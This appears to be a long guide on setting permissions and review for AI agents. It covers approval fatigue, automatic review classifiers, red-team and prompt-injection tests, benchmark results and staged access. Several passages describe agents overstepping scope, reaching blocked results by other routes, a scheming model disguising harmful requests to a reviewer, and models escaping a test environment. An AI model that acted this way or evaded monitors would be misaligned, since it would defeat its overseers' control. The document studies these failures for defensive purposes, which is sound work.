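Each method has a different limitation. Logs record what large numbers of people did, but not whether they read the prompt or what their project was worth. In surveys, people explain their reasons, but their answers depend on memory and are influenced by their wish to appear responsible. An experiment can compare designs on identical actions, but it removes the real consequences. Most of this evidence also comes from software developers, and only Yan's participants resemble the general public.

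These findings conflict less than they seem to. Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful with deletions, while many of Wu and colleagues' respondents approved deletions without close review. Both can be true of the same person. Someone who glances at most requests and spends three seconds on a deletion is being more careful than usual, but may still not be reviewing it closely.

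A broad setting can also prevent a developer from making the careful judgement at all. A developer may intend to refuse any request to delete customer files, but if an old rule lets the agent run Python without asking, the request never appears. Whoever added the rule probably wanted fewer prompts and wasn't thinking about customer files. Bypass mode suppresses such requests for a whole session. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents encourage this problem by setting permissions for an entire session or project, although the stakes can change from one action to the next.

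Users weigh the stakes of the requests they consider, but they choose settings largely to avoid interruptions, and those settings stay in place afterward. The evidence for this is fairly good for coding agents and thin for other kinds of agents. A deployer can't assume that an agent with loose settings is doing low-stakes work, or that users will tighten the settings when the work becomes more dangerous.

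### Defaults and shared settings

If users won't reliably match permissions to the stakes, the default settings have to do more of that matching. Wu and colleagues recommend rules that let low-risk actions run freely, require approval for risky ones and block some entirely. Deployers can sort actions into these groups using the list they make when rating the stakes. Reading project files and running a sandboxed test might need no prompt, while a change to the production database would always need one. This leaves fewer prompts, and a person is more likely to read three a day than 36 in an afternoon.

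When Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August, people who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time suggestion to switch. Anyone who had chosen bypass mode as their default would have kept it too. In automatic review, Claude Code ignores rules as broad as "allow Python" but leaves them in the settings file. According to Anthropic, these rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company that wants to remove them has to find and delete them.

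Teams have a further reason to agree on settings because developers choose such different ones. If ten people's agents can all reach the same customer database, its exposure depends largely on the most permissive person's settings. Anthropic's documentation describes how to store permission rules with a project's code, so that everyone working on it receives them, and how administrators can disable bypass mode so that individual users can't turn it back on. Administrators could also search for rules that allow interpreters and replace them with sandboxed access, since removing the rules alone would bring back the prompts.

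Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run without interruption, but the evidence from long coding sessions mostly supports this argument. The argument is weaker for an assistant that takes a handful of consequential actions a day. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action blocked the most overreach, and they took less than two and a half minutes to decide on all 18 actions.

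### The choices an agent offers

Yan argues that choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes. It looks like a cautious compromise because designers often place it between "allow" and "never". An interface could make the effect of "ask" clear by showing typical actions the rule would cover and estimating how many prompts it would produce. If the agent's task never needs private messages, "never" would be a better starting point than "ask", and the user could still make an exception.

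Yan also suggests that the agent learn from repeated approvals. If a user has approved several messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule for that person only and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline instead of a settled preference. Asking the user to confirm the new rule doesn't fully solve this, since a tired user may confirm it as automatically as they approved the messages. It seems safer to offer such rules only for reversible actions and to let the rules expire.

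Prompts could also contain better information. Salerno and colleagues want them to state whether and how an action can be reversed. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that routine work doesn't have to wait for a click. Wu and colleagues propose that the agent preview which files or resources an action will change, and keep a record that people can review as easily as a code change. Developers seem to want this kind of help. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59 per cent of the 175 who answered asked for clearer limits, more visibility or a way to undo mistakes.

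Users also need more ways to refuse a request. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another route, leaving the interviewee unsure whether it was still respecting the limits. "No" might mean that the agent should find a safer command, or that it should abandon the whole approach. A user who doesn't want an agent to read a password file probably doesn't want it to get the password some other way either, and the permission prompt should let them refuse both at once.

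A single rule about "sending messages" would therefore be too coarse for the office manager's email assistant. The manager could allow the assistant to save drafts, forbid it to forward password resets, and have it ask before writing to anyone new. It might ask only a few times a week, so the manager would have a fair chance of reading the address.

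## Deciding who reviews an action before it runs

An office assistant that asks its manager about new recipients may need an answer a few times a week, while a coding agent may take several hundred actions in an afternoon. Nobody can usefully check them all, so the deployer has to decide how to handle each action. There are six options, including letting it run unchecked, sending it to a second model and holding it for a person.

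| Choice | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | The action runs at once | Reading files the task needs |
| Run and log | The action runs at once, and somebody checks the records later | Changes that are easy to undo, such as edits to code under version control |
| Automatic review | A second model allows or blocks the action | Frequent actions that are usually harmless, such as shell commands |
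| Human approval | The action waits for one person | Rare actions with serious effects, such as changing a live database |
| Two people | The action waits until two people have agreed separately | Very large payments, or deleting backups |
| Never | Software outside the model refuses the action | Anything harmful that the task doesn't need |

Most agents will need several of these, so the deployer should record which one applies to each action on the list used to rate the stakes. Logging counts as a control only if someone reads the log. At Dayos, for example, a reviewer audits a sample of the low-risk tickets.

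### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes human involvement by the role the user plays. In its example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model and tools whichever role the user plays.

- An operator does the research and calls on the agent for help, such as search queries or a summary.
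- A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for opinions along the way.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, but can't otherwise intervene.

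Feng and colleagues recommend the operator's role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver's role for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. They think an observer may be enough if the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation. Companies often add an approval step because an action is dangerous, but an approver has taken little part in the work and may not know why the agent is requesting a particular command. Feng and colleagues worry that such a person will approve requests without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom, but they leave both problems open.

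The roles describe a user's relationship with an agent over a whole task, while the six choices apply to single actions. The same person might be an observer while the agent reads files and an approver when it is about to send a message. If an action is serious enough to need a person's judgement, it helps to involve that person while the agent is still planning, so that they understand the request when it comes.

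### Review rules at a science gateway

PegasusAI Studio is a fairly simple working example. It gives scientists coding agents that build and run large computations, called workflows, on computer clusters that many projects share. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe its default rules:

- The agent reads logs, run records and documentation without asking.
- It edits files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking.
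- It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder.
- It needs approval to submit a workflow to the cluster, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

The rule about the home folder protects the other rules, because that folder holds the agent's settings, as well as files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Job submission matters because it starts jobs on shared machines in the user's name. Software can apply all four rules without inferring the user's intent, since they depend only on the type of action and the location of the file.

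Having a user approve an agent's actions can involve few interruptions. In one case, a workflow to reconstruct images of the M87 black hole failed twice because required software packages were missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts in the chat.

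Most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators, and Thareja and colleagues selected their own cases. They also don't report how often users refused a submission or caught a mistake, so the case shows that the rules are workable but not how much harm they prevent. Because the agent can edit the workflow freely, a user who approves a submission accepts every change the agent has made since the last one, and could miss a bad edit by reading only the prompt.

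### What a review is worth

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and what it costs. For an action that is rarely harmful, review pays when

$$p \times L \times c > r + f \times b$$

Here *p* is the chance that the action does harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches. *r* is the cost of one review, *f* is the share of harmless actions the reviewer wrongly blocks, and *b* is the cost of each wrong block.

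An action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss costs an average of $10 each time it runs without review. The table shows how much each of three reviewers would save, using catch rates from an Anthropic experiment. The last column converts the saving into the working time of a developer who costs $90 an hour.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Saving per action | Equivalent developer time |
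|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers overall | 13.6% | $1.36 | 54 seconds |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | 20 seconds |
| Automatic classifier | 89% | $8.90 | About 6 minutes |

Even the tired testers would be worth having if they took less than 20 seconds per decision and never blocked anything by mistake. But few of a coding agent's actions are this risky. If an action has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss, the expected loss is one cent, which is less than half a second of the developer's time costs, so a person shouldn't review it.

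It helps to narrow down what needs review before choosing a reviewer. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. If ten of the 10,000 were harmful, and all ten were among those 720 because the sandbox made the rest safe, each reviewed action would have a 1-in-72 chance of doing harm. By the same calculation, a reviewer who caught only 13.6 per cent of harmful actions would then save about $19 per prompt.

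Wrong blocks can cancel much of the benefit of review. If each one takes five minutes of a developer's time, worth $7.50, a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions adds an average of about 3 cents per harmless action. At 37 per cent, the added cost is $2.78. Anthropic's classifier has had both error rates, in different tests. The true cost may be lower because an agent can often find another way to proceed without a person's help.

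The chance of harm is usually the least certain figure in the formula, so a deployer should try several values. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that the company couldn't survive or that money can't repair. The loss figure has to include harm to outsiders, who gain nothing from the time saved.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is Claude Code's version of automatic review. According to Anthropic, an action passes through it in these steps:

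1. Claude Code applies its standing rules. File reads and searches run immediately, as do commands that a narrow allow rule covers. Edits inside the project also run without review, because people can inspect them later through version control.
2. Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
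3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier considers it again and reasons before answering. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with no way to ask a person, the process ends.

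The classifier interprets requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the project's configured remote repositories. Anthropic notes that a company has to list its other code hosts and cloud storage before the agent can send anything there.

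Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's consent. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard denials, which apply even when a user asks for the action.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the output keeps most planted instructions away from the classifier. A separate check scans the output and warns the agent about suspicious text. However, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If an agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't use an earlier search result to determine whose job it is.

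In Anthropic's first tests, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change hadn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

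### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex runs ordinary commands inside a sandbox without review and asks for approval when an action needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user. The feature doesn't give Codex new permissions, and a few requests, such as permission to operate another app on the computer, still go to the user.

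| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads, searches and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool output and the agent's visible messages |
| Can the reviewer look things up? | No | Yes, with read-only checks |
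| Repeated blocks | Manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can leave auto mode | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer still checks |

The reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample and approved the rest. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduces interruptions by a factor of about 200. Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions in a set of artificial cases. They also found ways to mislead it, and they warn that a scheming model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

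The two companies have chosen different defaults. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code sessions in the terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, extending a change that Anthropic made for some plans in August. A user or administrator can choose a different default, but a project's settings can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't loosen the user's controls. In late October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

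In Codex, the user remains the default reviewer. OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Manual approval is less of a burden in Codex than in Claude Code because the Codex sandbox lets most commands run without a prompt.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The main evidence that automatic review can outperform people comes from Anthropic. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a plainly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

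The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Having a tester review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. For the $10 risk in the earlier example, that improvement is worth about 6 cents per action.

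Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

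Developers at work would probably do somewhat better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer might notice at once that a command would delete the week's work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so a classifier with a list of forbidden actions should recognise them. The experiment didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, and a reviewer can catch most dangerous commands by blocking too much.

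Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, but the difference is very large. Even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects as the testers did, they would stop about 54 per cent, well below 89 per cent. The result is fairly strong evidence that automatic review catches obvious dangers better than routine clicking does, but much weaker evidence about careful review.

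### Evidence from real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 or above counted as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

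These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier projects, which would make that mode look worse than it is. Flagging could also distort the comparison, because the safety systems may flag auto-mode sessions for harmful attempts that the classifier then blocks. Those sessions would add to the total without adding any harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often serious harm occurred across all sessions, so a deployer can't use the figures to estimate how likely it is in either mode.

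Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested how auto mode handles attacks. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The gain on the withheld attacks matters most, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them.

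Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, compared with 19.03 per cent when the model had full access and no reviewer.

The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode, because even without it only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average. The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewer helps, since the success rate fell by about two-thirds. These figures are a poor basis for choosing between the products today, because Anthropic commissioned the test, the test used a specially built browser connection without either company's own browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

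### When the danger is the wrong target

Automatic review does much worse when a command is ordinary but its target is wrong. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files and code branches. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves out something important, such as which items the agent may touch.

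In the first independent test of auto mode, published in April, it missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. This was partly because 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Version control protects source code well enough, but it may not undo the effects of a live system reading such a file. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of those that weren't permitted and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of those that were.

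*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The table shows the results for the original requests, then for the same recorded actions after the researchers added a sentence stating which items the agent could change.

| Product | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly approved, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
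|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The percentages don't rank the products fairly, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions and the numbers are small. Claude Code's reviewer also varied across three runs, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The agents also differed, with forbidden changes remaining at the end of 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 24 of Qwen Code's and 54 of Codex's.

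In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. When the request says that the agent may delete only the user's own files, the reviewer blocks the same command. The reviewer erred the first time because nobody had told it about this limit, and a more capable model can't reliably guess such a limit either.

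Using a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 because the stronger model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. A deployer who looked only at the catch rate would have concluded that the upgrade worked, but wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

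Even when the request stated the limits, a reviewer without tool output couldn't always check who owned a job, because a command to cancel it may contain only a number. In tests of a common reviewer with several models, adding the output reduced the share of job cancellations it missed from 60 to 4 per cent. Anthropic withholds that output to protect the classifier from planted instructions, but doing so also makes the classifier worse at catching this mistake.

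The other weakness appeared in Codex, which rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. That is the wrong rule for a file that belongs to someone else, though it might be sensible for a scratch file. A company that wants ownership to be a firm limit should enforce it through permissions.

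AmPermBench is meant to be difficult, so its miss rates don't predict how often automatic review fails in ordinary work. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's description of the limits would have gaps. No one has tested people on the same actions. The user who made the request would know whose files they meant. That gives them an advantage over any model, but only if they read the prompt closely enough to notice a colleague's name.

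The results of Anthropic's experiment and AmPermBench are therefore compatible. A classifier is good at recognising commands that would be dangerous in almost any project, but poor at recognising those that are wrong only because of something the user knows and hasn't said. A deployer can easily improve its decisions about the latter by writing down which projects, owners and environments each task covers.

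### Where human approval still earns its place

Human approval makes the most sense when the action is rare and its effects are serious, and when the approver knows something the reviewer doesn't. People who have only a few decisions to make also seem able to do much better than the paid testers. In Yan's experiment, the group that decided on every action blocked overreach at more than four times the testers' rate and spent about eight seconds on each decision. If they caught the same share of the $10 risk, they would save about $6 per action and use about 20 cents' worth of time at the developer's rate.

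The two studies measured different things, since the overreach in Yan's study was mostly mild and much more frequent. People probably pay more attention when they often find something to refuse. But the comparison shows that 13.6 per cent isn't a fixed property of human reviewers.

A model can also choose which actions a person should review. In Yan's experiment, a model sent every overreach action to participants for review, who still approved 46 per cent of them. Sending people fewer requests helps only if they can tell which ones to refuse.

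Some people who rely heavily on auto mode keep certain actions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, describes three:

- Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure or sends changes to live services.
- Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally approves each review that Claude writes of other people's code.
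- Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Anthropic chose these customers, so their practices show what some satisfied users do, not what works best. Their exceptions still match the factors in a stakes rating. A production change can do a lot of damage, and nobody can take back a message that a colleague has read. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it acknowledges in its earlier article that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully.

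The approver needs to know what the command will do, which may not be clear from its text. One option is to run it first where its effects can be undone and look at the result. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests reviewers in a set-up where, if the reviewer blocks a command, the system rolls it back and tells the agent why. This could work for changes to files or a copy of a database, but not for sending an email or making a payment.

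Requiring a second reviewer still lets most dangerous actions through if neither reviewer pays attention. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions would together catch about 25 per cent, while two who each catch 60 per cent would catch 84 per cent. In practice, each may assume that the other has checked, so the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's answer. The delay and extra salary are easiest to justify for actions that could ruin the organisation or that one dishonest employee could exploit.

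For a high-stakes production change, the engineer could approve a short plan that names the database, the tables and the permitted changes. People seem to examine plans more critically than single commands. The plan would also give the automatic reviewer the limits that were missing in AmPermBench. The reviewer could then check the routine steps, while the engineer approved the command that alters live data. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but it would leave the engineer with one or two decisions instead of fifty.

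## Widening and withdrawing permissions over time

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that organisations give agents narrow access at first, widen it in phases and withdraw it after failures. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the guidance jointly on 1 May 2026.

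The agencies sort the risks into five categories. They put privilege first because an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. Design and configuration risks include checking a permission only when the system starts. Behaviour risks include deception and shortcuts like the one Andrew's agent took. Structural risks come from the links among agents and tools, which let one error spread. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task and nobody can work out which one caused a bad result.

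One hypothetical example of a privilege failure involves a procurement agent. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which include changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity. The attacker can do this much only because nobody has reconsidered the agent's access since launch.

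### Official caution and commercial practice

The agencies are cautious because security standards for agents are immature, evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and agents may behave differently during evaluation. Until this improves, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Some firms already go further. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has given Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its core systems, including its customer records and data warehouse, and at least some of what those systems hold is very likely sensitive.

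The firms widened their agents' permissions mainly because approving every action had become a bottleneck. Nuro's overnight experiments are also scored numerically, so the agent can check whether a change helped. Garner's Evan Magnussen says standard workflows and records of what agents do give the company confidence, and that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records would be very dangerous. The firms still keep some limits. Nuro's engineers, for example, forbid commands that delete whole folders.

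This practice conflicts with the guidance less than it seems to. A proposed code change is easy to discard, so Nuro's overnight work may be low-risk even though it runs unattended for hours. The agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents to agree and a person to approve. These controls would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

Australia's later advice leaves more room to widen an agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published it on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The directorate noted that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, and predicted that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses, increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance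 mature, and have a way to halt the agent. Cyber defence is seldom low-risk, since an agent that can isolate an infected server can also take down a healthy one. The low-risk rule therefore makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit.

Neither the agencies nor the firms report how often agents in production do harm. The agencies illustrate their advice with invented scenarios, and Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article. So a deployer that wants to give agents more than low-risk work has to collect its own evidence.

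### Four stages of access

The procurement agent could have earned its access in four stages. The payment limits in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | What forces a step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read invoices, orders and contracts | Its summaries match the records in a checked sample | A data leak, or an attempt to read other files, ends its access |
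| Proposals | Also draft payments for a clerk to approve | Clerks who catch planted errors make few corrections, and hidden instructions don't change its drafts | A new source of documents, such as a public upload form |
| Limited writes | Also pay existing suppliers up to $500 without approval | A clean record long enough for the higher limit, and a successful test of the stop procedure | A new model, a new tool or a wrong payment |
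| Wider action | Also pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 without approval | None, because this is the ceiling | Any event above, or audits that fall behind |

How far to reduce the agent's permissions depends on what happened. If the company adds a tool, that tool can start at the first stage while the others stay where they are, provided someone checks for dangerous combinations. A new model affects everything the agent does, so the agent should go back to proposing actions while the company reruns old invoices. A new data source may bring in text from strangers, so it calls for new attack tests. After an incident, the agent should lose the relevant access until somebody knows the cause.

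*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for coding agents, with five levels from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for one class of task at a time and loses it automatically if, for example, a model upgrade worsens one of its measures. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require a falling rate of corrections and a person's recorded authorisation before an agent moves up, but demotion is automatic. This asymmetry is sensible because a needless promotion can do much more harm than a needless demotion, which takes up some of the clerk's time. However, their formula requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never move up. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's output and didn't test the promotion rule.

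An agent may also need to lose authority even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed a certain level of volatility. If the market is then severely disrupted, those tests no longer justify the agent's level of authority, and it might have to make smaller trades or only recommend them. The new limit must also apply to orders that were approved earlier but not yet placed, so the software that places them has to check the current limit again. Shajari tested this design only with simulated trading.

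The last stage should be a fixed ceiling that the deployer sets from the stakes rating. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that an agent promoted on manipulated evidence can then rise only as far as the ceiling. The ceiling has to limit what the agent could do by combining or repeating permitted actions. The procurement agent therefore needs a daily spending limit as well as a limit on each payment, or it could make a hundred payments of $5,000 in one day.

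### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does harm in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 clean runs support a claimed rate below 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 support one below 1 in 10,000. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

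A few clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, but ten runs can't show that. Ruling out a 5 per cent rate takes 59 clean runs, and ruling out 0.5 per cent takes 598. Taneja and Weber set no number of clean runs for actions such as destructive commands and changes to access rights, because a clean record doesn't make those actions reversible.

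Their company sells software that counts approvals this way and resets the count to zero after a rejection. Even with the reset, an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time will eventually complete 59 clean runs in a row, after an average of 392 runs in total. The 95 per cent confidence applies to a single series of runs, so a deployer should limit how often an agent can start again.

The length of the record should depend on the stakes. Suppose a wrong payment by the procurement agent loses the whole amount. With a $500 limit, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 loses at most 50 cents per payment on average. With a $5,000 limit, keeping the average loss that low requires an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean runs to establish instead of 3,000. If the agent handles 40 invoices a day, it would need 75 working days to collect 3,000 runs and about three years to collect 30,000. The company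 will probably have replaced the model by then, so it may do better to keep requiring a clerk's approval for payments above $500.

Even if an agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each payment wrong, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong over 1,000 payments. When a company's agents have a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes.

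### When the record doesn't carry over

The calculation assumes that future work resembles the work in the record. Three thousand invoices from a dozen suppliers may amount to little more than a dozen independent tests, because each supplier uses the same layout every time. Similarly, 500 commands that a coding agent runs in one afternoon aren't 500 independent runs. If the record contains no invoices in foreign currencies, the company can learn little from it about how the agent will handle the first one.

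Taneja and Weber acknowledge another problem with records built up while a person reviews the agent's work. If a clerk has been stopping bad payments, the clean record is partly due to the clerk, who will no longer be checking once the agent makes payments by itself. The company should count every harmful draft as a failure, even if the clerk rejected it, and have someone else audit a sample of the drafts the clerk approved.

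A changed model needs a new record, and comparing it with the old one takes many runs when failures are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model before and after additional training. In that paper, 2,000 runs of each version typically showed no failures, and measuring the two rates directly would take a few hundred thousand runs. Rerunning old invoices on a new model is still worthwhile because it can reveal a large decline, but it can't rule out that a rare failure has become twice as common.

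Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, the odds that the harm rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall by a factor of about 14. The same result lowers the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only about a quarter. A clean test of a given size is therefore least informative about the rarest harms, some of which are the most serious.

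Attackers undermine the inference most, because they choose what the agent reads. Thirty thousand invoices from honest suppliers contain no hidden instructions, so processing them correctly doesn't show that the agent would resist such instructions. An attacker who finds wording that works can also reuse it the next day. The company needs evidence from people who have tried hard to attack the agent. Since they may miss something, it also needs to limit the agent's permissions so that the damage from a successful attack would be tolerable.

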